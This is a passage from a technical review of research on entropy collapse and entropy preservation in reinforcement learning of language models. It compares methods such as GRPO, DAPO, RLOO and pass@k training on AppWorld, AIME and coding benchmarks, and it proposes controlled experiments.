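*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. Its method, Entrocraft, makes entropy follow a chosen curve by filtering the answers used for training. It discards answers with positive advantages when entropy is below the target range, and answers with negative advantages when entropy is above it. In the example about the divisors of 360, if entropy were too low, Entrocraft would discard the three right answers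 and train the model only on the five wrong ones.

Because the mechanism stays the same, the researchers could compare different entropy curves. The best one started high and declined steadily to a slightly lower level. They report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and that accuracy improved for up to four times as long before levelling off. However, a higher target also makes the filter discard right answers more often, so even this design does not separate the effect of entropy from that of choosing different answers.

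### The Apple experiments

Petrenko and colleagues' study meets more of the conditions than most. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 90 AppWorld tasks. In each task, the model writes code over up to 30 turns and sees the output or error message after each one. The training reward was the share of the task's checks that passed. They tested the models on 168 normal tasks and 417 harder ones, counting a task as solved only if every check passed. They ran each method three times and used separate validation tasks to choose among the saved models.

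RLOO made one on-policy update per batch, while the other methods went through each batch twice. LOOP is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The entropy bonus's coefficient adapts in the same way as REPO's. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the change in entropy from the starting model to the chosen one.

| Method | 8B, normal | 8B, hard | 8B, entropy | 32B, normal | 32B, hard | 32B, entropy |
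|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46 | 21 | −64% | 67 | 46 | −57% |
| LOOP | 40 | 19 | −53% | 66 | 45 | −60% |
| GRPO with bonus | 48 | 26 | −6% | 71 | 49 | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49 | 25 | −9% | 73 | 54 | +7% |
| GSPO | 56 | 32 | +2% | 69 | 51 | −14% |
| *DAPO* | 51 | 28 | +40% | 73 | 52 | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53 | 30 | −2% | 78 | 58 | +102% |
| RLOO | 53 | 32 | +4% | 77 | 61 | −36% |

GRPO and LOOP lost more than half of their entropy and had the two lowest scores in every test. REPO-R, which is GRPO with entropy control, beat GRPO by 3 to 8 points, and ADAPO beat DAPO by 2 to 6 points. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but they all go in the same direction. Bonuses, looser clipping and clipping by whole answers all helped, even though they change the updates in different ways, which makes it more likely that preventing the loss of entropy itself helped.

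Beyond that point, the amount of entropy explains little of the difference in scores. On the 8B model, five methods ended with entropy within 10% of its starting value, but their scores on the normal tasks ranged from 48% to 56%. On the 32B model, ADAPO scored higher than DAPO with a much smaller rise in entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than its final level. For each saved model, they plot test accuracy against cumulative entropy, the sum of the entropy at every step so far. The two rise together, more clearly on AppWorld than on AIME. But cumulative entropy grows with every training step, and accuracy usually rises during training too. A run that stays at 0.3 nats has a cumulative entropy of 15 after 50 steps and 30 after 100. If its accuracy rises from 30% to 40% in that time, the plot shows a positive relationship even though entropy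 never changed. This makes the plot weaker evidence than the table. Comparing different runs at the same step would avoid the problem.

The AIME results are much less favourable to entropy preservation. The team trained both models on 563 competition problems and limited answers to 4,096 tokens to make the test harder. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Entropy change |
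|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 53 | 39 | +28% |
| GRPO | 51 | 36 | +40% |
| REPO-R | 49 | 35 | +117% |
| ADAPO | 46 | 34 | +198% |
| *DAPO* | 43 | 31 | +519% |

The more entropy rose, the lower the score. GRPO's entropy did not collapse here, so there was no collapse for the remedies to correct. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO did lose 47% of its entropy, but REPO-R only matched its accuracy on AIME 2024, at 45%, and scored 34% to GRPO's 32% on AIME 2025.

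These runs are a weaker test than the AppWorld ones. The team had no validation problems for AIME, so they chose the saved models by their test scores. Accuracy also peaked very early in training, which left little time for preserved entropy to help. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers had already optimised it heavily for AIME, so further training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

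### Fresh answers without entropy control

RLOO's best 32B model, trained without entropy control, solved 79% of AppWorld's normal tasks and 71% of its hard ones, which put it at the top of the benchmark's public leaderboard at the time. The averages over three runs were lower, at 77% and 61%. ADAPO was one point ahead on the normal tasks and three points behind on the hard ones. The two methods reached similar accuracy even though RLOO's entropy had fallen by 36% and ADAPO's had doubled.

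RLOO succeeded after the team switched training to float16, the more precise 16-bit format. On-policy RLOO does not clip, so it can't have benefited from a reduction in the rounding errors that distort clipping. Float16 more likely helped in other ways, such as by making gradients more accurate. This suggests that poor updates cause some of the accuracy loss in off-policy runs and also cause entropy to collapse.

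Supporters of entropy preservation can answer that on-policy training itself preserves entropy, since RLOO lost less entropy than GRPO on both models. The AppWorld results fit either explanation.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with one, two or four updates per batch, using average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. With two or four updates (off-policy), entropy fell close to zero within a few steps and accuracy no longer improved consistently. With one update (on-policy), accuracy rose more slowly but ended higher. The result held when the on-policy and off-policy runs used the same number of problems per update, so smaller, noisier updates were not the main cause.

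The team then kept four updates per batch and tried to prevent the collapse. Accuracy rose with an adaptive entropy bonus that had a target of 0.2 nats, and also when $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ was increased from 0.2 to 0.25 or 0.265. At 0.28, the value from *DAPO*, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve. The samples were equally stale in all of these runs, so staleness alone cannot explain the differences. Because two quite different remedies helped, these results are good evidence that entropy collapse causes some of the damage in off-policy training, in mathematics and programming as well as in tool use.

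Entropy control may therefore be most useful to developers who cannot train on-policy. Strictly on-policy training leaves hardware idle because each model update has to wait for a new batch of answers. Methods such as ADAPO let generation and training overlap and recover much of the accuracy lost by training off-policy.

### Learning a second task

A model that has lost its entropy may do well on the task it was trained on but struggle to learn another. Petrenko and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on AIME problems with GRPO, *DAPO* or REPO-R, and then continuing on AppWorld. They also reversed the order of the tasks. In both orders, the GRPO models learned the second task poorly, while the *DAPO* and REPO-R models learned it much better. Each result is an average over three runs.

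The results from AIME to AppWorld are more interesting because the three methods had reached similar accuracy on AIME, so testing on AIME alone would not have shown the difference between them.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first stage. Each model appears to have continued with the method used to train it in that stage, and GRPO was already worse than the other two methods on AppWorld when it started from the original model. Training all three models on the second task with one method would show whether the lost entropy was responsible.

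### Different entropy before training

Because each remedy also changes the update rule, another approach is to vary entropy before reinforcement learning begins and then train every model the same way. However, the starting models may differ in more than their entropy.

Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, prepared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, in three ways. One version was prepared by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own answers and learned to match a 72-billion-parameter model's probabilities for each token. The other two imitated the larger model's correct solutions, one with a task instruction in the prompt and one without. Shen then trained all three versions with closely matched GRPO recipes on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and also tested them on MathVista, a broader set of math questions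 about images.

| Preparation | Entropy during GRPO | Geometry3K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.10–0.16 early, 0.07–0.11 late | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Imitation with instruction | 0.015–0.04 | 53.8 | 68.3 |
| Imitation without instruction | 0.015–0.04 | 53.1 | 70.6 |

The distilled model started with roughly five to eight times the entropy of the other two, but its accuracy was no better on either test. It reached its best Geometry3K score at step 559, compared with step 340 for the others, so it may have kept improving for longer.

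Distillation also used more training problems than imitation: all 2,101, rather than only the 807 that the larger model had solved within four attempts. Shen regards a comparison on the same 807 problems as the most important next step. No training run was repeated with a different seed. Geometry3K may also have left little room for improvement, since specialised methods for the same model score between 53% and 55%. The result is still evidence against a strong version of the entropy view, because two models that started with very little entropy learned as much as the one that started with plenty.

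In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) found a large difference in one model and almost none in another. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to imitate solutions to 5,000 programming problems and saved it after different numbers of passes through the data. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO with Clip-Higher from each saved model. They repeated the procedure with three seeds. They also removed training problems that closely resembled test problems, which eliminated about a fifth of the imitation data. Their entropy measure covers only the first token of an answer.

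| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO | pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 80.6 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 75.0 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 67.1 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 60.8 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 48.1 |

The model that was most accurate before GRPO became the worst. The same reversal appeared in single-attempt accuracy, which stayed between 28% and 34% during GRPO for the least-trained model but fell to 2% by step 200 for the most-trained one. Across the 15 runs, the best pass@10 had a rank correlation of +0.69 with entropy before GRPO and −0.75 with pass@1 before GRPO.

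This result matters to developers who choose a starting model only by its accuracy. But it does not show that low entropy caused the failure, because extra passes also change what the model has memorised and how easily it can learn something new. The gap was also much smaller in a fuller evaluation of the final models, with 128 attempts per problem. Pass@10 was 59.7% for the least-trained model and 55.3% for the most-trained one.

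Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to unanimous groups, in which all answers earn the same reward and so give no training signal. With eight answers per group, more than half of the groups are unanimous when the success rate is below 8.3%, and 85% are at a success rate of 2%. This explains why a model that has fallen to 2% would stay there, but not why it fell, because a unanimous group gives no signal in either direction.

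The second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, also lost entropy with more passes, from 0.40 to 0.19 nats, but its best pass@10 stayed between 86% and 89%. Before GRPO, it solved 35% to 41% of problems on the first attempt, so the answers in a group rarely all received the same reward. Low entropy seems to be a warning sign mainly when the success rate is also low.

Aphale and Liu also tried to restore entropy in the most-trained Qwen model with label smoothing, which teaches a model to give every token in the vocabulary a little probability. Its pass@1 before GRPO rose to 60%, but its best pass@10 during GRPO was only 21%. Pass@10 cannot be lower than pass@1 for the same model and problems, so if the two evaluations are comparable, GRPO must have severely damaged the model before the first check at step 50. This was a single run, but it is consistent with the results of uniform entropy bonuses,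 which spread probability over nonsense tokens and did not help the model explore.

### Familiar mathematics and unfamiliar tools

Petrenko and colleagues attribute the contrast between AppWorld and AIME to how much the model has to discover. A model that already knows the methods for AIME problems mainly has to use them more reliably, which lowers entropy. On AppWorld, the model has to find out which apps hold the information it needs and how to recover from errors.

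Their additional experiments with Qwen2.5-32B suggest that tool use alone does not make entropy important. That model solved nearly 40% of the normal AppWorld tasks before training, compared with less than 10% for the Qwen3 models. Although RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly this time and LOOP's did not, RLOO solved 72% of the normal tasks and 47% of the hard ones, only 3 points less than LOOP on each. Losing entropy may reduce accuracy only slightly when the model can already do much of the task.

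Jin and colleagues' mathematics results show a similar split. All six entropy-preserving methods in the table above beat GRPO on both years of AIME, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, all six scored 6 to 8 points lower than GRPO. They are all compared with the same GRPO run, which may have scored high on AMC by chance, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

Other studies of tool use also found no simple relationship between entropy and accuracy. *PaperGuide* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about scientific papers, argues that entropy is a less direct guide to performance when tool outputs add their own uncertainty. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared several ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model with the highest pass@16 had fairly high entropy, though not the highest, and had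 changed the least from its starting point.

Preserving entropy is therefore most likely to raise accuracy when the model succeeds occasionally. A model that already succeeds most of the time has less to discover, and more variety may still not produce a right answer if the model almost never succeeds, as in Verma's attempt to train a model to fix software bugs. No experiment has yet varied only the starting success rate.

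### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would separate the level of entropy from the method used to reach it:

1. Start from one model and choose two sets of tasks, one that it usually solves and one that it solves less than 10% of the time. Use test problems written after the model's pretraining ended.
2. Set three entropy targets, such as a quarter of the starting level, the starting level and twice that.
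3. Reach each target in three ways, for example with an entropy bonus, an adaptive clip and Entrocraft's filter. Run each combination with five seeds.
4. For every run, add a control that applies changes of the same size to randomly chosen tokens or answers, so that they have little systematic effect on entropy.
5. Continue until validation accuracy levels off. Then train every model with the same plain on-policy method until accuracy levels off again.

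The last step would remove most of the direct loss of accuracy from random choices, so the scores would better reflect what the model had learned while its entropy was higher. Each target would have 15 runs per set of tasks. If scores vary between runs by about 3 points, as they often did on AppWorld, a true difference of 3 points between two targets would be nearly three times its standard error.

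If entropy itself raises accuracy, the scores should depend on the entropy target, not on the method used to reach it, and the controls should gain little. If the choice of tokens matters more, the scores should differ between methods at the same target. A benefit only on the harder tasks would support Petrenko and colleagues' explanation and would also explain why so many tests on familiar mathematics have found small or inconsistent gains.

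## Does keeping entropy widen the set of problems a model can solve?

Preserving entropy could be worthwhile even if single-attempt accuracy stays the same, provided the model solves more problems at least once in many attempts. Some comparisons between trained models suggest that it does. Park and colleagues' higher-entropy runs had better pass@8 at similar average accuracy, and Yu and colleagues' models that kept more correct strategies tended to have higher pass@64. But a trained model can solve more problems than other trained models given many attempts and still solve fewer than the model it started from.

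### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting models, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested two programming models and one that solves problems with images.

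The trained models were ahead at pass@1, in one case by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. The starting models gained more from extra attempts and usually overtook the trained ones within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the starting 32B model led by about 9 points at pass@128.

The lists of solved problems show a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before training and 19 afterwards, all of which it had solved before. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 afterwards, only one of which was new.

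Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
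| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Over the first 150 steps, Omni-MATH accuracy rose by 15 points and coverage fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by only 3 points and coverage fell by more than 4. With 128 problems in each batch, the model had seen every training problem about 29 times by step 450. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over the last 300 steps, so it was mostly getting better at problems it had already practised. Much of the lost coverage may therefore come from overtraining on a small set.

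The paper's claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark is also too strong. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and on MATH-500 all six produced models that solved between one and six more problems than the starting model at pass@256. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six were slightly ahead.

### Lucky guesses and rare successes

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model with more varied answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance, so part of the starting models' lead at large $k$ could be luck.

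Yue and colleagues checked this in two ways. They removed 12 AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without writing out any reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the starting model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. On GSM8K, the starting model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

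A harder objection concerns what counts as being able to solve a problem. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so the starting model could already produce any right answer. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 2.5%. If training raises the success rate to 1%, that chance becomes 92%. For any practical purpose, the model has then learned to solve the problem, even though success was possible before training.

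Yue and colleagues argue that training adds no new reasoning paths, partly because the starting model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers. They measured this on only two AIME problems, so it is weak evidence about rare solutions to hard problems. The crossing curves are better evidence. They show that in these runs, training made more problems unsolvable within a few hundred attempts than it made solvable.

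### Longer and broader training

Researchers at NVIDIA were more optimistic, reporting that Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which continues training for many more steps, could expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Don't Mask the Environment* cites ProRL as evidence that long training with a KL penalty can widen that range.

The training in *Scaling Up RL* differs from Yue and colleagues' controlled run in several ways that could matter. Its tasks were far more numerous and varied, which put less pressure on the model to specialise. Its starting model also often put answers to logic puzzles in the wrong format. If a model used the right format in one attempt out of 1,000, its pass@256 could not exceed 23%, however well it reasoned. Learning the format would then greatly widen measured coverage without teaching the model to solve any puzzle.

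*Scaling Up RL* reports its large gains as averages over 16 attempts, so they could come from solving more problems or from solving the same problems more reliably. On some harder puzzle types, the model often made no meaningful progress even after long training. The team attributes this to missing skills or background knowledge and suggests teaching these first with additional examples.

The KL penalty probably does not explain the disagreement by itself. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. NVIDIA used a coefficient a tenth as large and also reset the reference model from time to time.

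Sampling more answers per problem may help. A solution that the model samples 2% of the time appears in 15% of groups of eight answers and 48% of groups of 32. Yue and colleagues' model had higher pass@128 when they used 32 answers, but they stopped that run after 220 steps, which may also explain the gain because shorter training reduces coverage less. NVIDIA later developed BroRL, a method based on larger groups. It increased the share of problems left after filtering out unanimous groups from 41% to 62%.

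### Adding randomness after training

If a trained model solves fewer problems only because its entropy has fallen, sampling at a higher temperature should recover the lost problems. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. On AMC 2023, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@$k$ improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. They conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

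*Don't Mask the Environment* reports a similar test on two versions of Qwen3-8B, both trained on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions. One learned to imitate only the agent's reasoning and commands, while the other also learned to predict the terminal's output. Both then went through the same GRPO training. The table gives their scores on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
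|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's side only, before GRPO | 9.2 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| Agent's side only, after GRPO | 12.3 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Both sides, before GRPO | 7.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 22.5 |
| Both sides, after GRPO | 11.0 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

GRPO raised pass@1 by the same amount in both models, but slightly narrowed coverage in one and widened it in the other. The model that had learned both sides also kept more entropy. To test whether this entropy explained its lead, the researchers raised the other model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.64, which made their entropies equal. None of the four scores changed by more than 0.7 points, that model solved no additional tasks, and the gap at pass@16 remained.

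So the average entropy of the finished models does not explain the gap. The better model's extra entropy was mostly in the later parts of commands, where the model chooses options and file paths, whereas a higher temperature adds randomness everywhere.

The test is limited by its small temperature change, which would raise an alternative's probability from 0.1% to only about 0.15%. The gap at pass@16 is also only three tasks, or about two standard errors, and the standard error doesn't account for variation between training runs.

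A temperature test on finished models also cannot show what entropy does during training, when it affects which answers the model learns from. In *Scaling Up RL*, sampling the training answers at a temperature of 1.2 gave steadier progress than 0.6, both early and late in training. Tightening the lower clip bound also raised entropy, but the model learned less well.

### More problems solved with less entropy

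*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes a clear case where entropy and coverage moved in opposite directions. Ding and Zhang found that in on-policy distillation, the student model improved about as much when they ignored its teacher and gave a fixed penalty to the student's least likely tokens as it did with the teacher.

They turned this into a method called On-Policy Self-Adaptation (OPSA), which uses neither a teacher nor a checker. It penalises the 20% of tokens in each answer with the lowest probability, whether the answer is right or wrong. The penalty ranges from 0.5 at the selected position with the lowest entropy to 1 at the one with the highest. Penalising an unlikely token moves probability to more likely ones. Where several tokens are plausible, penalising one of them can also even out their probabilities.

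Ding and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode switched off. The scores below are averages over three maths competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 90 problems in all. Negative Sample Reinforcement penalises wrong answers and ignores right ones.

| Method | Average accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 31.1 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 54.4 |
| Negative Sample Reinforcement | 24.1 | 58.9 |
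| OPSA | 35.8 | 65.6 |
| Starting model, thinking on | 35.2 | 71.1 |
| OPSA, thinking on | 40.7 | 72.2 |

OPSA had much lower entropy during training than GRPO or Negative Sample Reinforcement, yet it solved ten more problems than GRPO within 32 attempts. Its answers were also longer, averaging about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2024 to GRPO's 19,000. Length alone does not seem to explain the difference, because making GRPO's answers equally long did not improve its accuracy.

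With thinking on (the last two rows), the starting model already solved 71.1% of the problems, and OPSA raised this by a single problem. Most of the apparent widening therefore came from teaching the model to reason at length in a mode where it normally does not. Ding and Zhang accept that OPSA may not reach far beyond what the model could already explore. The experiment still shows that a model can solve more problems while its average entropy falls.

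### The theory of strategy collapse

Huang and colleagues saw accuracy drop suddenly late in training with GRPO and other standard recipes, and they attribute this to the model losing strategies. They count two answers as the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to updates from other answers. On MATH-500, pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more strongly linked in this way than pairs that used different methods.

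Their main theorem is about training with small steps on long answers. As long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, the model will, with high probability, soon put nearly all its probability for a problem on one strategy. The strategies' probabilities must add up to one, so when one gains, others lose, and a strategy that gets ahead is sampled and rewarded more often.

A second theorem says that an accurate model needs many usable strategies. If a test has $N$ problems, each with at least $m$ strategies at the start, and the model's accuracy is $P$, the total number of usable strategies must be at least

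$$C\,m\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a small correction for problems that share answers and $C$ is a constant. Huang and colleagues argue that training keeps removing strategies until the model can no longer meet this requirement, and accuracy then collapses.

The second theorem supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. With 500 problems, four strategies for each, 80% accuracy and $\gamma$ near zero, the formula gives $577\,C$. A model with one strategy per problem has at most 500, which would be too few if $C$ were 1. But $C$ may depend on the smallest probability that any strategy had at the start, which cannot exceed one quarter when there are four. If $C$ is a quarter, the requirement is only 144, and even perfect accuracy would need no more than 500. Huang and colleagues add that dropping from $m$ strategies to one removes more entropy than a working model can lose, but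 a model that always gave the same correct solution to each problem would have perfect accuracy and zero entropy.

The first theorem also predicts a greater loss of correct strategies than Yu and colleagues measured, since their models kept 84% to nearly 100% of them. This result does not directly contradict the theorem, because the runs were short and the strategies were grouped by meaning instead of by how they respond to training.

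The experiments are more useful than the proofs. Huang and colleagues track how similar the answers in a group have become with a warning index:

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction in which the logits would have to change to make answer $i$ more likely. The index is about 1 when these directions are unrelated and equals $G$ when they all point the same way. It rose above a threshold of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed, so developers could use it to stop a run in time. But the earlier rise does not show that lost strategies caused the collapse.

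Their remedy, the penalty on uneven growth among suggested methods, tests the cause more directly. During testing, the full method, Mesh Learning, has the model propose a method itself, without outside suggestions. Huang and colleagues report that it improved pass@128 on the two AIME sets by about 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 29 to 33 points for Qwen3-4B. The larger gain amounts to nine or ten more problems solved out of 30, far more than other methods have achieved. If this result holds up, it would strongly support preserving strategies directly, but inconsistencies in the paper's accuracy scores are a reason to wait for a replication.

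### Training for success in several attempts

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhipeng Chen et al., 2025) proposes training directly for coverage, or pass@k, which is the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its coverage is $1-(1-p)^k$, and a small increase in $p$ raises coverage by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that increase. With $k=4$, that factor is 2.9 when the model is right 10% of the time and 0.004 when it is right 90% of the time. Training on pass@4 therefore concentrates on hard problems and gives easy ones almost no weight.

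To apply this to a group of $G$ answers with $c$ right ones, score every possible set of $k$ answers, giving 1 to a set that contains a right answer and 0 to any other. An answer's advantage is the average score of the sets it belongs to, minus the average over all sets:

$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{\binom{G-c}{k}}{\binom{G}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{\binom{G-c}{k}}{\binom{G}{k}}-\frac{\binom{G-c-1}{k-1}}{\binom{G-1}{k-1}}$$

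Suppose there are eight answers and $k$ is 4. The table compares these advantages with ordinary ones, before any division by the standard deviation.

| Right answers | Ordinary, right | Ordinary, wrong | pass@4, right | pass@4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.500 | −0.071 |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.071 | −0.043 |
| 5 | 0.375 | −0.625 | 0 | 0 |

When five answers are right, every set of four contains at least one of them, so the problem no longer affects training, whereas ordinary training would keep pushing the model towards the solutions it already prefers. When only one answer is right, it gets seven times the advantage that each right answer gets when three are right. In ordinary training, it gets 1.4 times as much.

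This objective doesn't reward entropy or a second method for a problem the model already solves, and it gives no signal when all eight answers are wrong. It may still preserve some entropy, because it stops training on easy problems, which reduce entropy fastest. Jia and colleagues' reward budgeting works on a similar principle.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, change the starting point of the answers instead. A small model from a different family begins a solution, and the model in training has to finish it:

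1. The small model writes a full solution to each training problem.
2. The researchers cut it just before the step at which the larger model's entropy drops most, which is where it has adapted to the unfamiliar text.
3. In 20% of cases, the larger model continues from this opening. In the rest, it starts from the problem alone.

They tested this on six mathematics benchmarks, with openings written by Gemma-2-2B.

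| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@32 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 27.8 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 38.3 | 58.1 | 61.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with openings | 39.0 | 58.4 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 26.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 40.1 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO with openings | 40.1 | 61.0 | 65.1 | 71.2 |

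As Yue and colleagues found, the original model overtakes the one trained with ordinary GRPO when both get enough attempts, here between 16 and 32. The openings recovered about two thirds of the coverage that the general model lost under GRPO, and more than half of what the mathematics model lost. At pass@128, both models still scored below their starting points.

When Shen and colleagues had another language model judge the openings, it rated most of them as unhelpful or misleading. But better openings from Qwen models helped less, apparently because they resembled what the larger model would have written anyway.

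Shen and colleagues also found that more entropy did not always bring more coverage. Using openings more often raised entropy further, but pass@128 for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.7% with openings in 20% of cases to 67.9% with openings in half of them, almost the same as with none. They report no repeated runs, so the exact numbers may shift.

Removing the upper clip raised pass@32 by 5 points in Park and colleagues' experiments, compared with gains of 2 to 3 points at pass@128 from weak-model openings. The models, benchmarks and numbers of attempts differ, so the larger gain doesn't show that entropy control works better. Because Park and colleagues compared trained models only with each other, their result shows that a looser clip can reduce the narrowing of coverage, but not that it lets a model solve problems that were out of reach before training.

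### A test on problems the model has never solved

The best test of wider coverage uses problems that the starting model has failed many times. If it fails a programming task 10,000 times, its success rate is probably below 0.03%, and its chance of a success in 128 further attempts is below 4%. A trained model that solved a third of such tasks in 128 attempts would have wider coverage by any useful definition. The starting model should also get 128 new attempts, because some of its earlier failures will have been bad luck. A second set of tasks, which the starting model solves rarely but often enough to measure, would show what training loses.

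Researchers could test whether entropy is responsible by training the same model with ordinary GRPO, with two different ways of keeping entropy high, and with pass@$k$ advantages. They would repeat each run with several seeds and test every model at its own best temperature. If entropy itself matters, both ways of preserving it should add similar numbers of newly solved tasks. If pass@$k$ training adds as many while entropy falls, developers could aim for coverage directly and treat entropy as a warning sign. Counting the distinct methods among the correct solutions would show whether models that keep more methods also solve more new tasks, as Huang and colleagues' account predicts.
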